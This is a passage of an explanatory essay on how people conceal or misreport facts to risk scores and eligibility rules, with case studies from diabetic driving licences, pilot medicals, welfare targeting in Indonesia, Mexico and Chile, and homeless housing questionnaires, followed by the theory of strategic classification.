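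To see how this affected the records, Pedersen-Bjergaard, Færch and colleagues (2015), in *The Influence of New European Union Driver's License Legislation on Reporting*, reviewed the 2010 to 2012 files of 309 patients with type 1 diabetes at one hospital clinic in Hillerød. They also asked the patients to report their severe episodes in an anonymous questionnaire. The British diabetes consultant Scott (2015), in *Laws with unintended consequences*, printed the main figures with a commentary.

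| | Clinic records before the rule | Clinic records, 2012 | Anonymous questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe episodes per patient-year | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Patients with more than one episode | 5.6% | 1.5% | 11.4% |

Recorded episodes fell by 55 per cent in the first year of the rule. Chance alone would produce a fall that large about three times in a hundred. Most of the fall came from patients with repeat episodes, who stood to lose their licences. In a clinic of 309 people, about 17 had a second episode on record before the rule and about 5 had one afterwards, while about 35 admitted to one anonymously.

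Better health doesn't easily explain the drop. Patients' average blood sugar went down between 2010 and 2012, and tighter control usually makes severe lows more common.

### Testing the 30 per cent

Dividing the recorded rate by the anonymous one (0.19 / 0.63) gives a reporting rate of about 30 per cent, so about 70 per cent of severe episodes never reached the file. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the questionnaire, which relied on patients' memories.

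Two of the same researchers had earlier tested how well patients remember severe episodes. In *Recall of severe hypoglycaemia and self-estimated state of awareness*, Pedersen-Bjergaard, Pramming and Thorsteinsson (2003) followed 230 patients for a year, logged their episodes as they happened, and then asked them what they remembered. Almost 90 per cent were right about whether they had had a severe episode. Those with many episodes forgot some, so the overall rate based on recall was 15 per cent too low. If the patients in Hillerød forgot as much, their true rate was about 0.74 and the reporting rate only 26 per cent.

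Patients may also report too many episodes, by counting older ones as part of the past year. But the 2012 files could be complete only if patients had reported more than three times as many episodes as they actually had. The clinic's files also depend on memory, because patients describe their episodes at appointments. They may forget different things there than on a questionnaire, so part of the gap between the two sources is not concealment.

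The study has other weaknesses that are harder to quantify. It covers one clinic and has no comparison group exempt from the rule. A few patients have many episodes, and one person with 20 would add 0.06 to the clinic's rate. A separate survey of the Danish Diabetes Association's members found a rate of 2.9 severe episodes a year for type 1 patients, more than four times the anonymous figure from Hillerød. Fewer than a third of the members invited took part, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. If 2.9 were the true rate, the clinic's files would have captured only 7 per cent of episodes. The evidence that reporting fell sharply in 2012 is much stronger than the evidence for the 30 per cent figure.

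The rule does not explain every missing episode. If the true rate was already 0.63 in 2011, the files held about 67 per cent of episodes that year, so a third were missing before the rule existed. Healio's *Severe hypoglycemia reports in EU drop with driver's license legislation* (2014) quotes the researchers as saying that medical records represent only "the tip of the iceberg". On these numbers, the new rule more than halved the share of episodes that the clinic could see.

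### From a licence rule to a risk score

The Hillerød patients faced a threshold written by legislators, not a fitted model, and every patient could work out which answer would lose them the licence. That is probably why the concealment was concentrated around the second episode. A statistical score weights many features, and the institution often keeps the weights secret, so a patient may not know which answer is dangerous. They might conceal less, or they might hold back harmless facts as well, and the Danish figures can't show which.

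When patients withhold facts, they damage records that the clinic needs for its own work. The doctors in Hillerød could have used news of a second episode to change the patient's insulin or monitoring. Scott adds that one episode makes the next more likely, because people who have had several lose some of the warning symptoms. A hospital that trained a model on the 2012 files to find patients in danger would have had about 5 repeat cases to learn from, although the questionnaire suggests that there were about 35. Missing episodes would also make the model's inputs less accurate, and past episodes help to predict future ones. This is an inference from the records, as no one has reported building such a model.

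The law has changed since, and reporting may have changed with it. Scott objected that the rule treated an episode in bed like one in the daytime, although severe lows are more common at night. *Commission Directive (EU) 2016/1106* (European Commission, 2016) revised the rule to reflect newer knowledge about episodes during sleep and the proper length of a ban. Under the rule as restated in a new directive (European Union, 2025), a driver with repeated severe episodes can keep a licence if a medical authority supports it and reviews the case regularly. If the episodes happened during waking hours, the driver must wait three months after the latest one.

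Lorry and bus drivers must meet a higher standard of no severe episodes in the previous 12 months, which gives them a reason to conceal even one. An analyst who pools files from before 2012, the years of the strict rule and the period since 2016 is therefore mixing several reporting rates, and could mistake the effect of a change in the law for a change in patients' health.

### Who would conceal an episode

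The Hillerød figures describe the clinic as a whole, but surveys give some idea of which patients hold back. The Czech Republic adopted the same rule in 2012, and Brož, Brabec and colleagues (2015), in *Fear of driving license withdrawal in patients with insulin-treated diabetes mellitus*, surveyed patients at five clinics anonymously online. Of the 912 invited, 663 took part. Asked whether they would tell their doctor about a severe episode even if it could cost them their licence, 26 per cent said they probably or certainly would not, and another 26 per cent were undecided. Among patients with type 1 diabetes, 32 per cent would conceal it, compared with 14 per cent of those with type 2.

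These answers are about an imagined situation, so they don't give an actual reporting rate, but they suggest that the rate depends on features a model would use, such as the type of diabetes. Brož and colleagues found that patients were most likely to conceal an episode if they partly needed a car for work and had more than two episodes of low blood sugar a month. The probabilities they give, 0.647 for this group and 0.353 for everyone else, exactly match the shares of all decided patients who would report and who would conceal. This looks like a mix-up, so the size of the difference is best ignored.

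In the Danish members' survey, members who had thought about under-reporting to keep their licences had three times the odds of having had a severe episode. Patients who consider withholding facts are therefore more likely to be the ones a risk model is meant to identify.

*A cross-sectional questionnaire study* (Baxter, Baillie and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 189 adults with type 1 diabetes at a clinic in Edinburgh. Of the 30 who reported a severe episode in the past year, 40 per cent held a driving licence, compared with 79 per cent of those who reported none. A model trained on these answers would treat not having a licence as a strong sign of danger.

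One possible explanation is that drivers concealed their episodes, as the survey was not anonymous, since the researchers also read the patients' health records. But some patients had lost their licences because of their episodes. Four of those who reported an episode had surrendered a licence, compared with three in the much larger group who reported none. Poverty probably matters too, because poorer people are less likely to drive, and two-thirds of the patients with an episode lived in the more deprived areas, compared with 38 per cent of the others. The data can't show how much of the difference each cause explains.

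Anonymity doesn't guarantee a true rate either. Barnard-Kelly, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Driving-Related Glucose Monitoring Practices Among Insulin-Treated Adults With Type 2 Diabetes*, surveyed 500 drivers in Britain and the United States, and 34 per cent reported a severe episode in the past year. In the Czech survey, which was also anonymous, 8.5 per cent of patients with type 2 diabetes did. The populations differ, and Barnard-Kelly and colleagues recruited from a panel of research volunteers and excluded users of continuous glucose monitors. An analyst who estimated the reporting rate by dividing clinic records by a survey could be wrong by a factor of four, depending on the survey used.

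Devices that log blood sugar automatically make it harder for patients to hide readings, but not impossible. One member of the British forum wrote that the hospital downloads the data from her pump and meter at every visit, so she cannot hide anything. Another keeps the bad readings on a second meter that never goes to the clinic.

### Pilots who avoid doctors

Pilots in the United States need a medical certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly, and they must tell the agency about diagnoses, medicines and visits to health professionals. William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 pilots for *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (2022). Fifty-six per cent had at some time avoided health care because they feared losing their certificate, 46 per cent had sought informal medical advice, and 27 per cent had withheld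 or misrepresented something on a written health questionnaire. The pilots chose whether to take part, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to do so, which means the shares among all pilots could be lower.

Patients who avoid doctors distort health data more than those who see a doctor but withhold facts. A diabetic who hides an episode still has a diagnosis, a prescription and regular blood tests on file, whereas a pilot who only asks a friend about his low mood has no record of it. He is wrongly labeled healthy in the FAA's records, his insurer's records and any research database built from either. If the FAA fitted a model to its certificate holders' records, pilots would look healthier in the data than they are, and those most afraid of seeing a doctor would look healthiest.

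People who hide an illness in one setting may disclose it in another where they benefit from doing so. In 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that federal authorities were investigating nearly 5,000 pilots, all military veterans, suspected of drawing disability benefits for conditions they had not declared to the FAA. Some may have exaggerated their conditions to get benefits, some may have lied to the FAA, and some may have misunderstood a form. A mismatch between the benefits and aviation files shows that one is wrong, but not which one.

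### Fear, embarrassment and doubt that it matters

Patients often withhold information for reasons other than fear of losing something. Andrea Gurmankin Levy and colleagues ran two online surveys of American adults for *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information to Clinicians* (2018). In one survey, 81 per cent of about 2,000 people, whose average age was 36, had at some time withheld relevant information from a clinician. In the other, 61 per cent of about 2,500 people, whose average age was 61, had done so. They most often hid that they disagreed with the clinician's advice or had not understood it.

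Patients most often said they had withheld facts because they did not want to be judged or lectured. Among those who had withheld something, 82 per cent gave this reason in the younger sample and 64 per cent in the older. About half or more in each sample said they had been embarrassed. The question covered a whole lifetime, so the survey can't show how often patients withhold any particular fact. But people who rated their own health as poor were more likely to have withheld something. If that also holds for the outcomes that models predict, reporting rates are lowest among the people who are most often ill.

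In the past few years, American clinics have increasingly asked patients whether they have enough food, secure housing and working heating. The answers can guide referrals or go into social risk scores. Long, Paredes Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives on Health-Related Social Needs Screening in Primary Care*, interviewed 32 Black and Latine patients at four clinics in Worcester, Massachusetts. On the researchers' questionnaire, 29 reported trouble with food, energy or housing, but many weighed up whether to tell their clinic. They worried about being accused of fraud, reported to child protection or deported, fears that also keep families away from services altogether. They also doubted that telling the clinic would help, because clinics often handed over a sheet of telephone numbers and never followed up.

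DesRoches, Wachenheim and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician and Patient Perspectives on the Exchange of Sensitive Social Determinants*, heard a different worry in focus groups with 126 patients and carers, who feared that clinicians would think less of them or give them worse care if the record showed their income, education or where they lived. Black patients, disabled patients, Spanish speakers and LGBTQ+ patients raised this most. People were more open with a family doctor they trusted, but less willing to let that doctor pass the information on. In separate groups, 109 clinicians said that they avoided the questions too, because they felt uncomfortable, lacked time or had no help to offer.

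Neither study measured how often people withhold facts, and participants who agree to discuss a subject for a fee are not a random sample. The studies are useful because they report why people withhold. A clinic may record little hunger among Spanish-speaking patients because few are hungry or because patients who expect to be judged don't report it, and its records will look the same in both cases.

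The reasons also call for different remedies. A patient who fears a decision has reason to speak if the clinic can no longer trigger it, as when a licence depends on a medical opinion and not on a count of episodes. Changing the licensing rules does not remove embarrassment, but a questionnaire filled in alone may ease it. Patients who doubt that a fact is relevant need to be told why it matters, or to get help after reporting it. The Hillerød figures can be used to roughly separate fear of the new rule from the other reasons, because the rule took effect in January 2012 and nothing suggests that patients became more embarrassed then. If the true rate of episodes did not change, about 0.21 of the 0.44 episodes per patient-year missing from the 2012 files were already missing in 2011, and the other 0.23 disappeared with the new rule. Fear of the rule therefore accounts for about half of the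 gap, and the rest is a mixture of embarrassment, doubt, forgetting and fear of the informal driving bans that doctors could already impose.

### Opting out of data sharing

Some patients are willing to let their own doctor know a fact but don't want anyone else to have it. Since 2018, England's national data opt-out has let patients stop the health service from using identifiable information about them for research and planning, without affecting their treatment. In the summer of 2021, when the government planned to collect family doctors' records in a central database, more than a million people opted out in a single month. The government postponed the scheme, but the total number of opt-outs had already passed three million, or about one registered patient in twenty, and later counts have stayed above that level.

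Researchers can reweight for age, sex and area, which the published counts include, but not for illness, because the counts contain no diagnoses. For a common condition, the possible error is small. Suppose 10 per cent of the patients in the data have a condition, and the rate is twice as high among those who opted out. The true national rate is then 10.5 per cent, though in a practice where 30 per cent have opted out it would be 13 per cent. The problem is bigger for rare and sensitive conditions. If 0.2 per cent of the remaining patients have one, but 2 per cent of those who opted out do, the data understate the true national rate by nearly a third. These rates are invented, and the real gap for any sensitive diagnosis is unknown.

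The European Union is setting up a much larger scheme, the European Health Data Space, which will let approved researchers, companies and public bodies reuse health records and will let patients opt out. For *Secondary use under the European Health Data Space* (2025), van Drumpt, Chawla and colleagues interviewed 16 experts on the scheme. Several expected patients to tell their doctors less, and two spoke of people avoiding care altogether. These are professionals' forecasts, not measurements of patient behaviour. Interviewees also raised the problem of coarse opt-outs, under which a patient who objects only to commercial use, for example, may have to refuse every use.

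Opting out of data sharing harms a model less than withholding facts does, because the health service can count the patients who opt out, whereas a patient who conceals an illness stays in the data as a healthy person. Patients who dislike an all-or-nothing opt-out, or have never heard of it, can still withhold facts from their doctor.

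## False answers on welfare questionnaires

A patient can often hide a fact from a doctor by not mentioning it, but a welfare questionnaire asks directly, so an applicant who wants to hide something usually has to lie. The lie changes the decision only if it moves the household across the threshold. The household in the invented formula got the benefit by denying its television. If it had also had a concrete floor, the same lie would have lowered its score only from 135 to 115, still above the limit of 100, and it would have got no benefit.

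False answers can also damage the formula if people repeat them in the survey the agency uses to estimate its weights. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 households own a refrigerator, and that owners spend 30 more per person than non-owners. If 15 per cent of the owners deny having one, those 90 households make up 18 per cent of the 490 recorded as non-owners. The measured gap in spending shrinks by the same 18 per cent, from 30 to about 24.5. When the agency refits its formula, it gives refrigerators too little weight, which makes the formula worse at separating richer households from poorer ones.

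This calculation assumes the liars are typical owners, but poorer owners may have more reason to lie because they are closer to the threshold. Suppose half of the owners spend 10 more than non-owners, the other half spend 50 more, and all 90 liars come from the poorer half. The owners who still report a refrigerator are then richer on average than all owners, so the measured gap rises to about 32. The refitted formula would penalise honest poor owners slightly more than before.

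### The television question in Indonesia

In 2015 Banerjee and colleagues arranged for the Indonesian government to add two questions to the census it uses to choose beneficiaries. One asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms, and the other about either active SIM cards or a modern toilet. The researchers randomly assigned the versions to Indonesia's 34 provinces. Sixteen provinces asked about televisions and 18 about rooms, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies on Reported and Actual Asset*. The researchers chose televisions and SIM cards because they could check ownership against the records of shops and telephone companies.

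In March 2016, about six months after the census, a separate national survey asked about 291,000 households about all four items. In the provinces where the census had asked about televisions, the share of households reporting one was 1.7 percentage points lower, a fall of about 15 per cent, since only 11 per cent of households reported a television. Reports of SIM cards, rooms and toilets did not change. By March 2017 the gap in reported televisions had shrunk to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

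Households had nothing to gain by lying on the survey, because the agencies that choose beneficiaries cannot see who gave which answer. Some people presumably didn't know this, or didn't believe it.

A real fall in ownership that large would have required television sales in those 16 provinces to drop by 61 per cent over the six months. The researchers' preferred estimate was a rise of about 5 per cent, which could be chance, and the data ruled out any fall larger than about 4 per cent. Shop figures don't show households giving televisions away, but the survey would normally still count those televisions in their new households. The SIM card records showed no clear change either, though they were too noisy to rule out a moderate one.

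Banerjee and colleagues also calculated how much each lie would help a household qualify if the government's formula had included the new items, which it did not. Denying a television would raise many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. Televisions are also easier to hide than rooms or toilets, because enumerators usually walk through the house. The researchers suggest this may explain why people lied only about televisions, but the explanation is tentative because households didn't know the formula and could only guess which answers mattered.

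The false answers would probably have done little harm to a formula refitted on the 2016 survey. Of every 1,000 households in the television provinces, about 110 owned a television and about 17 of those denied it. Those 17 were less than 2 per cent of the households that reported no television, so if they were typical owners, the measured gap in spending between owners and non-owners would have shrunk by less than 2 per cent. False denials do more damage when the possession is common, as in the refrigerator example.

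The experiment found an effect for one possession in one country, and it measured only the extra lying that a new question caused, not how many people lied to the census itself. The census visited only about 40 per cent of households, while the survey covered the whole population. If only the visited households changed their answers, more than a third of their television owners must have lied. If word spread through the village meetings that the government held before the census, the lying was shared among more households. Nobody knows why the effect faded. People may have stopped worrying about their answers once the government began using the new list of beneficiaries in early 2017, but the study could not test this.

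### Hidden cars and imaginary toilets in Mexico

Mexico's Oportunidades programme paid poor families if their children went to school and the family attended a clinic. The average payment was about $30 a month, or roughly 30 per cent of a typical recipient's spending, according to the Wilson Center's *Mexico's Oportunidades*. When the programme expanded into cities in 2002, applicants went to a registration office and answered questions about their homes and possessions. If their answers made them look poor enough, an official visited them at home to check the answers.

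*Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program* (Martinelli and Parker, 2009) compared what applicants reported with what officials found. The table uses the item-by-item figures that the economist Chris Blattman reproduced in *On the Top Ten list of things I wish I’d thought of*.

| Hidden possession | Share of owners who denied it | Falsely claimed item | Share of non-owners who claimed it |
|---|---|---|---|
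| Car | 83% | Toilet | 39% |
| Truck | 82% | Tap water | 32% |
| Video recorder | 80% | Gas stove | 29% |
| Satellite television | 74% | Concrete floor | 25% |
| Washing machine | 53% | Refrigerator | 12% |

The left-hand figures probably exaggerate how often applicants lied, because officials visited only people who had passed the first interview. Suppose 100 applicants own a car and half say so. If the office turns away 40 of the 50 honest owners and accepts all 50 liars, officials will visit 60 car owners and find that 83 per cent lied.

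The right-hand figures, by contrast, leave out the false claims that did the most harm, because a family that claimed to own enough goods to look comfortable failed the first interview and got no visit. Martinelli (2009), in *Subsidios condicionales a los pobres*, points out that home visits can correct for hidden possessions but do nothing for poor families who have already been screened out. He adds that the problem is hard to avoid, because the goods whose absence best indicates poverty are also the ones people are ashamed to lack.

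Applicants who hid a car stood to gain money, but those who claimed a toilet they didn't have reduced their chances of getting benefits. Martinelli and Parker attribute the false claims to embarrassment. They estimated how reluctant applicants were to admit lacking each item, and found that this reluctance was proportional to the share of households that owned it. Applicants who stood to receive larger benefits also hid more items and falsely claimed fewer. Errors from carelessness or misunderstood questions would not vary with the size of the payment in this way.

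In *Stigma in Welfare Programs*, Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2026) studied people who receive benefits but don't report them in surveys, where lying brings no money, and found signs of shame. Recipients were more likely to report their benefits if more people in their local network received them too.

Some of the false answers in Mexico were probably honest mistakes. The economist Silverio Murillo used a survey that separately asked husbands and wives in the same programme, then called Progresa, about 18 possessions. In 21.5 per cent of couples, the husband and wife disagreed about whether they had a refrigerator. One of them must have been wrong, so at least about 11 per cent of the answers were wrong. That is close to the 12 per cent of applicants without a refrigerator who claimed one, so embarrassment may have had little to do with it. Even on the item couples disagreed about most, 32.6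 per cent gave different answers, which implies an error rate of at least 16 per cent. Ordinary error is therefore unlikely to explain most of the false claims about toilets or the denials about cars.

Ordinary errors can still change who gets help. When Silverio Murillo applied a standard poverty index to the couples' answers, the result for 18 per cent of households depended on which spouse had answered. An agency that finds a false answer in a file therefore can't assume the applicant was trying to cheat.

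### Score drift in Chile

Indonesia ran its census every few years and kept the formula secret, but Chile's system was permanent, so applicants had years to learn which answers counted. Until 2007 Chile scored households with the Ficha CAS, which gave weight to possessions, and families hid their televisions and washing machines. The government then switched to the Ficha de Protección Social (social protection card). The new score left out possessions and was based on how much each adult could be expected to earn, given their schooling, work experience and similar facts, with an adjustment for the household's needs.

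Families responded by leaving out husbands and other adults who could work. The Comité de Expertos, a panel that the government convened in 2010, calculated that a typical couple with two children scored 11,645 points, but only 4,972 without the head of the household. The cut-off was 11,734 points for the most vulnerable 40 per cent of the population and about 6,034 for the poorest tenth, so this one omission moved the family from just inside the first group to well inside the second. Claiming a disability could also lower a score by thousands of points, because the formula assumed that a severely disabled adult could earn nothing and needed a carer who could earn nothing either.

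The formula was officially secret, but the ministry had told the public which vulnerabilities it considered, and websites taught people how to lower their scores. *De la Ficha de Protección Social a la Reforma de la Focalización* (Larrañaga, Falck and colleagues, 2014) compared data from the card's first 18 months with the 2003 round of CASEN, a national household survey that doesn't affect anyone's benefits. On the card, 44.6 per cent of households reported a disabled member, compared with 17.7 per cent of similar households in the survey. Women headed 39.3 per cent of the card's households and 23.8 per cent of the survey's. Some of the gap may be real, because the two sources are about five years apart and families with a disabled member had more reason to get a card.

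The next table shows the share of people assessed each year whose score put them in the poorest tenth of the population.

| 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 33% | 33% | 31% | 35% | 40% | 46% | 52% |

Poor people are more likely to apply, so even with honest answers, more than 10 per cent of applicants would have had scores in the range for the poorest tenth of Chileans. In 2010 the card covered about 65 per cent of the population. Even if these had been the poorest 65 per cent, the poorest tenth would have made up only 15 per cent of them, but 35 per cent had scores in that range.

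The rise after 2009 is harder to interpret. Families could ask for a new assessment, and those who expected a lower score had the most reason to do so. In March 2012 the minister announced that no score would go up for a year and limited new assessments mainly to changes in who lived in the household, the changes families most often misreported. The later figures also cover far fewer people, about 560,000 in 2013 against 4.4 million in 2007. Economic growth should have had the opposite effect, because rising earnings should have lifted people above cut-offs still based on 2003 data. False answers probably explain much of the drift, but these figures can't show how much.

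The total number of people with low scores is better evidence that the card was making worse decisions. By January 2010, 3.77 million people had scores in the range meant for the poorest tenth, a group of at most 1.67 million, so the card had placed at least 2.1 million people too low by its own standard. The formula still worked reasonably well on answers that people had no reason to falsify. When the Comité de Expertos applied it to the 2006 CASEN survey, scores generally rose with income. The panel concluded that the card's main weakness was relying on information nobody checked.

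When officials checked only some of the information, false answers shifted to the rest. Officials took pension data from government records, so families couldn't hide a grandmother's pension, but they could list her as a separate household at the same address. Razmilic (2014), in *¿Dónde están los hombres?*, found that households on the card had an average of 2.54 members in 2012, compared with 3.41 in the 2011 CASEN survey, although poorer households are usually larger.

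Razmilic also argued that the false answers had spread to surveys that don't affect benefits. Among people aged 26 to 55, the card listed only 75 men for every 100 women. In CASEN the ratio for the whole population fell from 94.8 men per 100 women in 2006 to 90.8 in 2011, and it fell only among people of working age. Razmilic suspected that families were giving government interviewers the same answers they had given for the card. The ratio was also lower in the 2012 census than in the 2002 one, but that comparison is weaker because the 2002 census counted everyone who slept in the home on a single night, while the 2012 census asked who usually lived there.

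The government used the CASEN survey to estimate the card's weights. If families left out men with jobs, the survey would undercount earners and overstate poverty, and a formula refitted to it would reproduce those errors. Razmilic's study, unlike the Indonesian one, had no comparison group, so the main evidence is the timing and the ages of the missing men. Household changes unrelated to the card could account for part of the fall.

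The government tried to replace the card with a longer questionnaire, but families gave similar answers. Among households that completed both, 37.7 per cent reported a disabled member on the new one and 40.1 per cent on the old one. The current register, which dates from 2016, checks many answers against official records. *A 10 años de la implementación del RSH* (Henoch, 2026) reports that it still places more than half of the population in the bracket for the most vulnerable 40 per cent. Henoch's employer, the free-market think tank Libertad y Desarrollo (2026), says that people still under-declare their income, especially if they work informally. Official records contain little about informal work, so the register depends on what people report.

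Officials also caused some of the errors. Larrañaga and colleagues report that staff in some Chilean municipalities helped families get low scores, and in Colombia officials altered scores outright.

### The VI-SPDAT housing questionnaire

Homeless people in the United States often have to admit to painful or risky facts to get help. To decide who gets scarce housing, many American cities and counties use the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), which has 34 mostly yes-or-no questions about housing, health, daily life and personal risks. People who score 0 to 3 usually get no housing subsidy, those who score 4 to 7 are assessed for temporary help with rent, and those who score 8 or more are assessed for permanent housing with support services (Petry, Hill and colleagues, 2021, *Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision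 Assistance Tool and Returns to*).

The VI-SPDAT's questions cover drug use, illness and abuse, and each "yes" can raise the score. Someone who answers "no" because they are ashamed of an addiction, or afraid of who will hear about it, can miss out on housing. An outreach worker or volunteer may ask the questions in the street or over the phone, sometimes at the first meeting. The questionnaire gives points by fixed rules that were not fitted to outcomes, so false answers change people's scores but not the weights.

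Some evidence suggests that people leave things out of their answers. In Travis County, Texas, people often failed to report illnesses that were in their hospital records, but seldom reported illnesses that were not. The gap varied between conditions, and some people may not have known their diagnosis or understood the question. A North Carolina study of 197 chronically homeless adults, summarised by Petry and colleagues, found that VI-SPDAT answers correlated only weakly with answers to established questionnaires on trauma, health and substance use. People may have withheld facts, or the VI-SPDAT may ask about them badly.

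The same person can also get different scores. In *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)*, Brown and colleagues (2018) examined the records of 1,495 people in one Midwestern area and found poor agreement between repeated assessments and between interviewers. They suggested three possible reasons: poorly trained staff, people giving answers that sounded respectable, and staff misreporting scores to get their clients housed. They didn't test any of these, so coaching and inflated scores remain plausible but unmeasured. If some clients hide problems and staff exaggerate others, the average score could look normal while many individual scores are wrong.

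Researchers disagree about whether the scores predict who will become homeless again. Brown and colleagues found that people with higher scores were somewhat more likely to return to homeless services within two years, but the difference could have been due to chance. Petry and colleagues used records from 16 communities and found that people with higher scores were more likely to return, whatever kind of housing they had moved into. Neither study shows how accurate the scores would have been if people had answered honestly. The scores also help decide who gets housing, and housing reduces the risk of return, so a score that correctly identified the people most at risk could look like a poor predictor because those people were then housed.

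Ordinary errors are common in shelter residents' answers. *Unhoused and Mismeasured* (Meyer, Wyse and colleagues, 2025) compared their answers to the American Community Survey with administrative records. The residents reported their age, gender and citizenship fairly accurately, but many who had a formal job or received food stamps said they didn't. Their error rates on economic questions were moderately higher than those of people in housing. The survey doesn't decide anyone's benefits, so the residents had nothing to gain by denying a job, but the same answer on a benefit form would look like an attempt to cheat.

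Errors do more harm to housing allocation if they are more common in some groups than in others. Petry and colleagues summarise a 2019 study by Wilkey and colleagues of four areas in Oregon, Virginia and Washington State, in which people of colour were 32 per cent less likely than white people to get a high score. In another study, white women generally scored higher than Black women, although trauma or abuse was similarly common in both groups. Staff who use the questionnaire told researchers that some groups' scores did not match the need they saw, and partly blamed a lack of trust between the person asking and the person answering.

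One of the largest studies so far, Rehn's *Chronically Inaccurate?* (2026), suggests that these gaps led to worse decisions. It covers 57,767 Utah records from the VI-SPDAT and three related questionnaires. People of colour, men, older adults and veterans got lower scores than others, even though they often faced greater risks. People of colour also had one of the highest rates of return to shelters when they received no housing. A score a few points too low can have serious consequences, since half of the people who received no housing voucher were back in a shelter within 28 days, while the median for people in permanent supportive housing was 1,522 days.

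Rehn's records can't show why the scores were too low. Wilkey and colleagues found that most parts of the questionnaire favoured problems that white people were more likely to report, such as sleeping on the street and using drugs. If the choice of questions is the main cause, people of colour would score too low even if everybody answered openly, and building trust would not close the gap. If people are withholding facts, they might still withhold them from an interviewer they have just met, even if the questions were better.

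## Changing circumstances to fit the scoring rule

People can also change their actual circumstances instead of lying about them. In Indonesia hardly anyone seems to have done so, since television sales stayed about the same. Selling a television, making extra phone calls or taking a course means giving up money, time or comfort, and the theory of strategic classification starts from that sacrifice.

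### Raising the threshold

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) set out the standard model in *Strategic Classification*. An institution announces a rule that turns features into a decision. Each person has features x, can move to other features x′ at a cost, and picks the x′ that makes this difference largest:

benefit of the decision at x′ − cost of moving from x to x′

When people change their features to fit the scoring rule, their true labels stay the same. The institution foresees these changes and chooses the rule that will make the fewest mistakes after everyone has made them.

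Suppose a college should admit everyone who scores 60 or more, because those people would finish the course. A place is worth 10 to every applicant and each extra point costs 2, so an applicant can add up to 5 points before the cost exceeds the benefit. Someone on 57 would spend 6 to reach 60, while someone on 54 would have to spend 12 and so doesn't try. If people who would just break even also raise their scores, the college admits everyone who started at 55 or above, including those who started below 60 and will fail.

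The college can fix this by raising the threshold to 65. Only applicants who start at 60 or above can reach it, so the college admits the same people it would have admitted if nobody had changed their score. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, prove that this works for any formula that adds up weighted features, as long as everyone faces the same costs. The threshold must rise by the benefit divided by the cost of a point, here 10 / 2 = 5. If people can raise several features, they all choose the one that adds the most score per unit of cost, and that feature determines how far the threshold must rise. If a practice test added points at a cost of 1 each, every applicant would take practice tests and the threshold would have to rise by 10.

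The higher threshold restores the college's accuracy at the applicants' expense. If ten people have each score, the 50 people with scores from 60 to 64 now spend a total of 300 to get places they deserved anyway. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines the "social burden" as the amount that qualified people must spend to be accepted. In its model, an institution that raises its threshold to protect its accuracy increases this burden.

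### Applicants who pay more to move

Some people find it harder to raise their scores than others. Suppose the burden of adding a point is still 2 for half of the applicants, but 5 for the other half because they have less money or free time. A place is worth 10 to both groups, so the first group can add 5 points and the second only 2. The table is based on ten people from each group at every score.

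| Threshold | Unqualified low-cost applicants admitted | Qualified high-cost applicants rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 63 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 64 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 65 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Each of these four thresholds produces 30 mistakes, and any other produces more. The college's choice among the four only decides whether the mistakes favour people who can raise their scores easily or harm people who can't. At 65, the threshold that worked when both groups could raise their scores equally easily, every mistake is the rejection of a qualified person from the group that finds it harder.

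*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2019) shows that the institution's best rule in such a setting wrongly admits some members of the group with lower costs and wrongly excludes some members of the other. It also shows that a subsidy for the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off, as can happen in the college example. Suppose the college chooses 62, the lowest of the tied thresholds, and then pays half the costs of the high-cost group, whose members can now add 4 points. Its best choice is now a threshold of 64 or 65, with only 10 mistakes. If it picks 64, it admits the same high-cost applicants as before, but they must reach a higher score. Those on 61 used to pay 5 for one point and now pay 7.5 for three, and those on 62 used to pay nothing and now pay 5. The low-cost applicants also lose, because they face a higher threshold without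 a subsidy.

The model assumes that the college knows how hard it is for applicants to gain each point. A welfare agency rarely knows how hard it is for a family to do without a motorbike, and until recently nobody had measured such burdens and used them to design a scoring rule.

### A phone app in Nairobi

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, report what they believe is the first field test of a rule designed to withstand gaming. They modelled the test on Kenyan "digital credit" companies, which use an applicant's phone records to decide whether to lend. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out one such lender's formula, and then took $30,000 in a day.

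Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people based on a prediction about them, such as their income. They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones in Nairobi and installed an app that logged calls, texts, battery charging, locations and the use of other apps, which yielded more than 1,000 features. The app did not record what people said or wrote. At enrolment, participants also answered a survey about their lives and took a reasoning test, which supplied most of the labels.

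This design let the researchers measure how gaming distorted the data separately from how it degraded the model. A participant who makes 50 extra calls changes a feature but not their income, which the researchers knew from the survey. They could therefore compare what a rule paid each person with what it should have paid, which an agency can't do if it can't check incomes.

### What it costs to send another text

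Each week the app offered every participant a "challenge". In control weeks people received a flat payment and had no reason to change their behaviour, so the app recorded what they did naturally. In other weeks it paid them for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to a limit. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random, and some rates were deductions. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports that focus groups had worked out the best ways to change each behaviour and that every new participant discussed such methods. Participants therefore started with knowledge that ordinary loan applicants might need months to gain.

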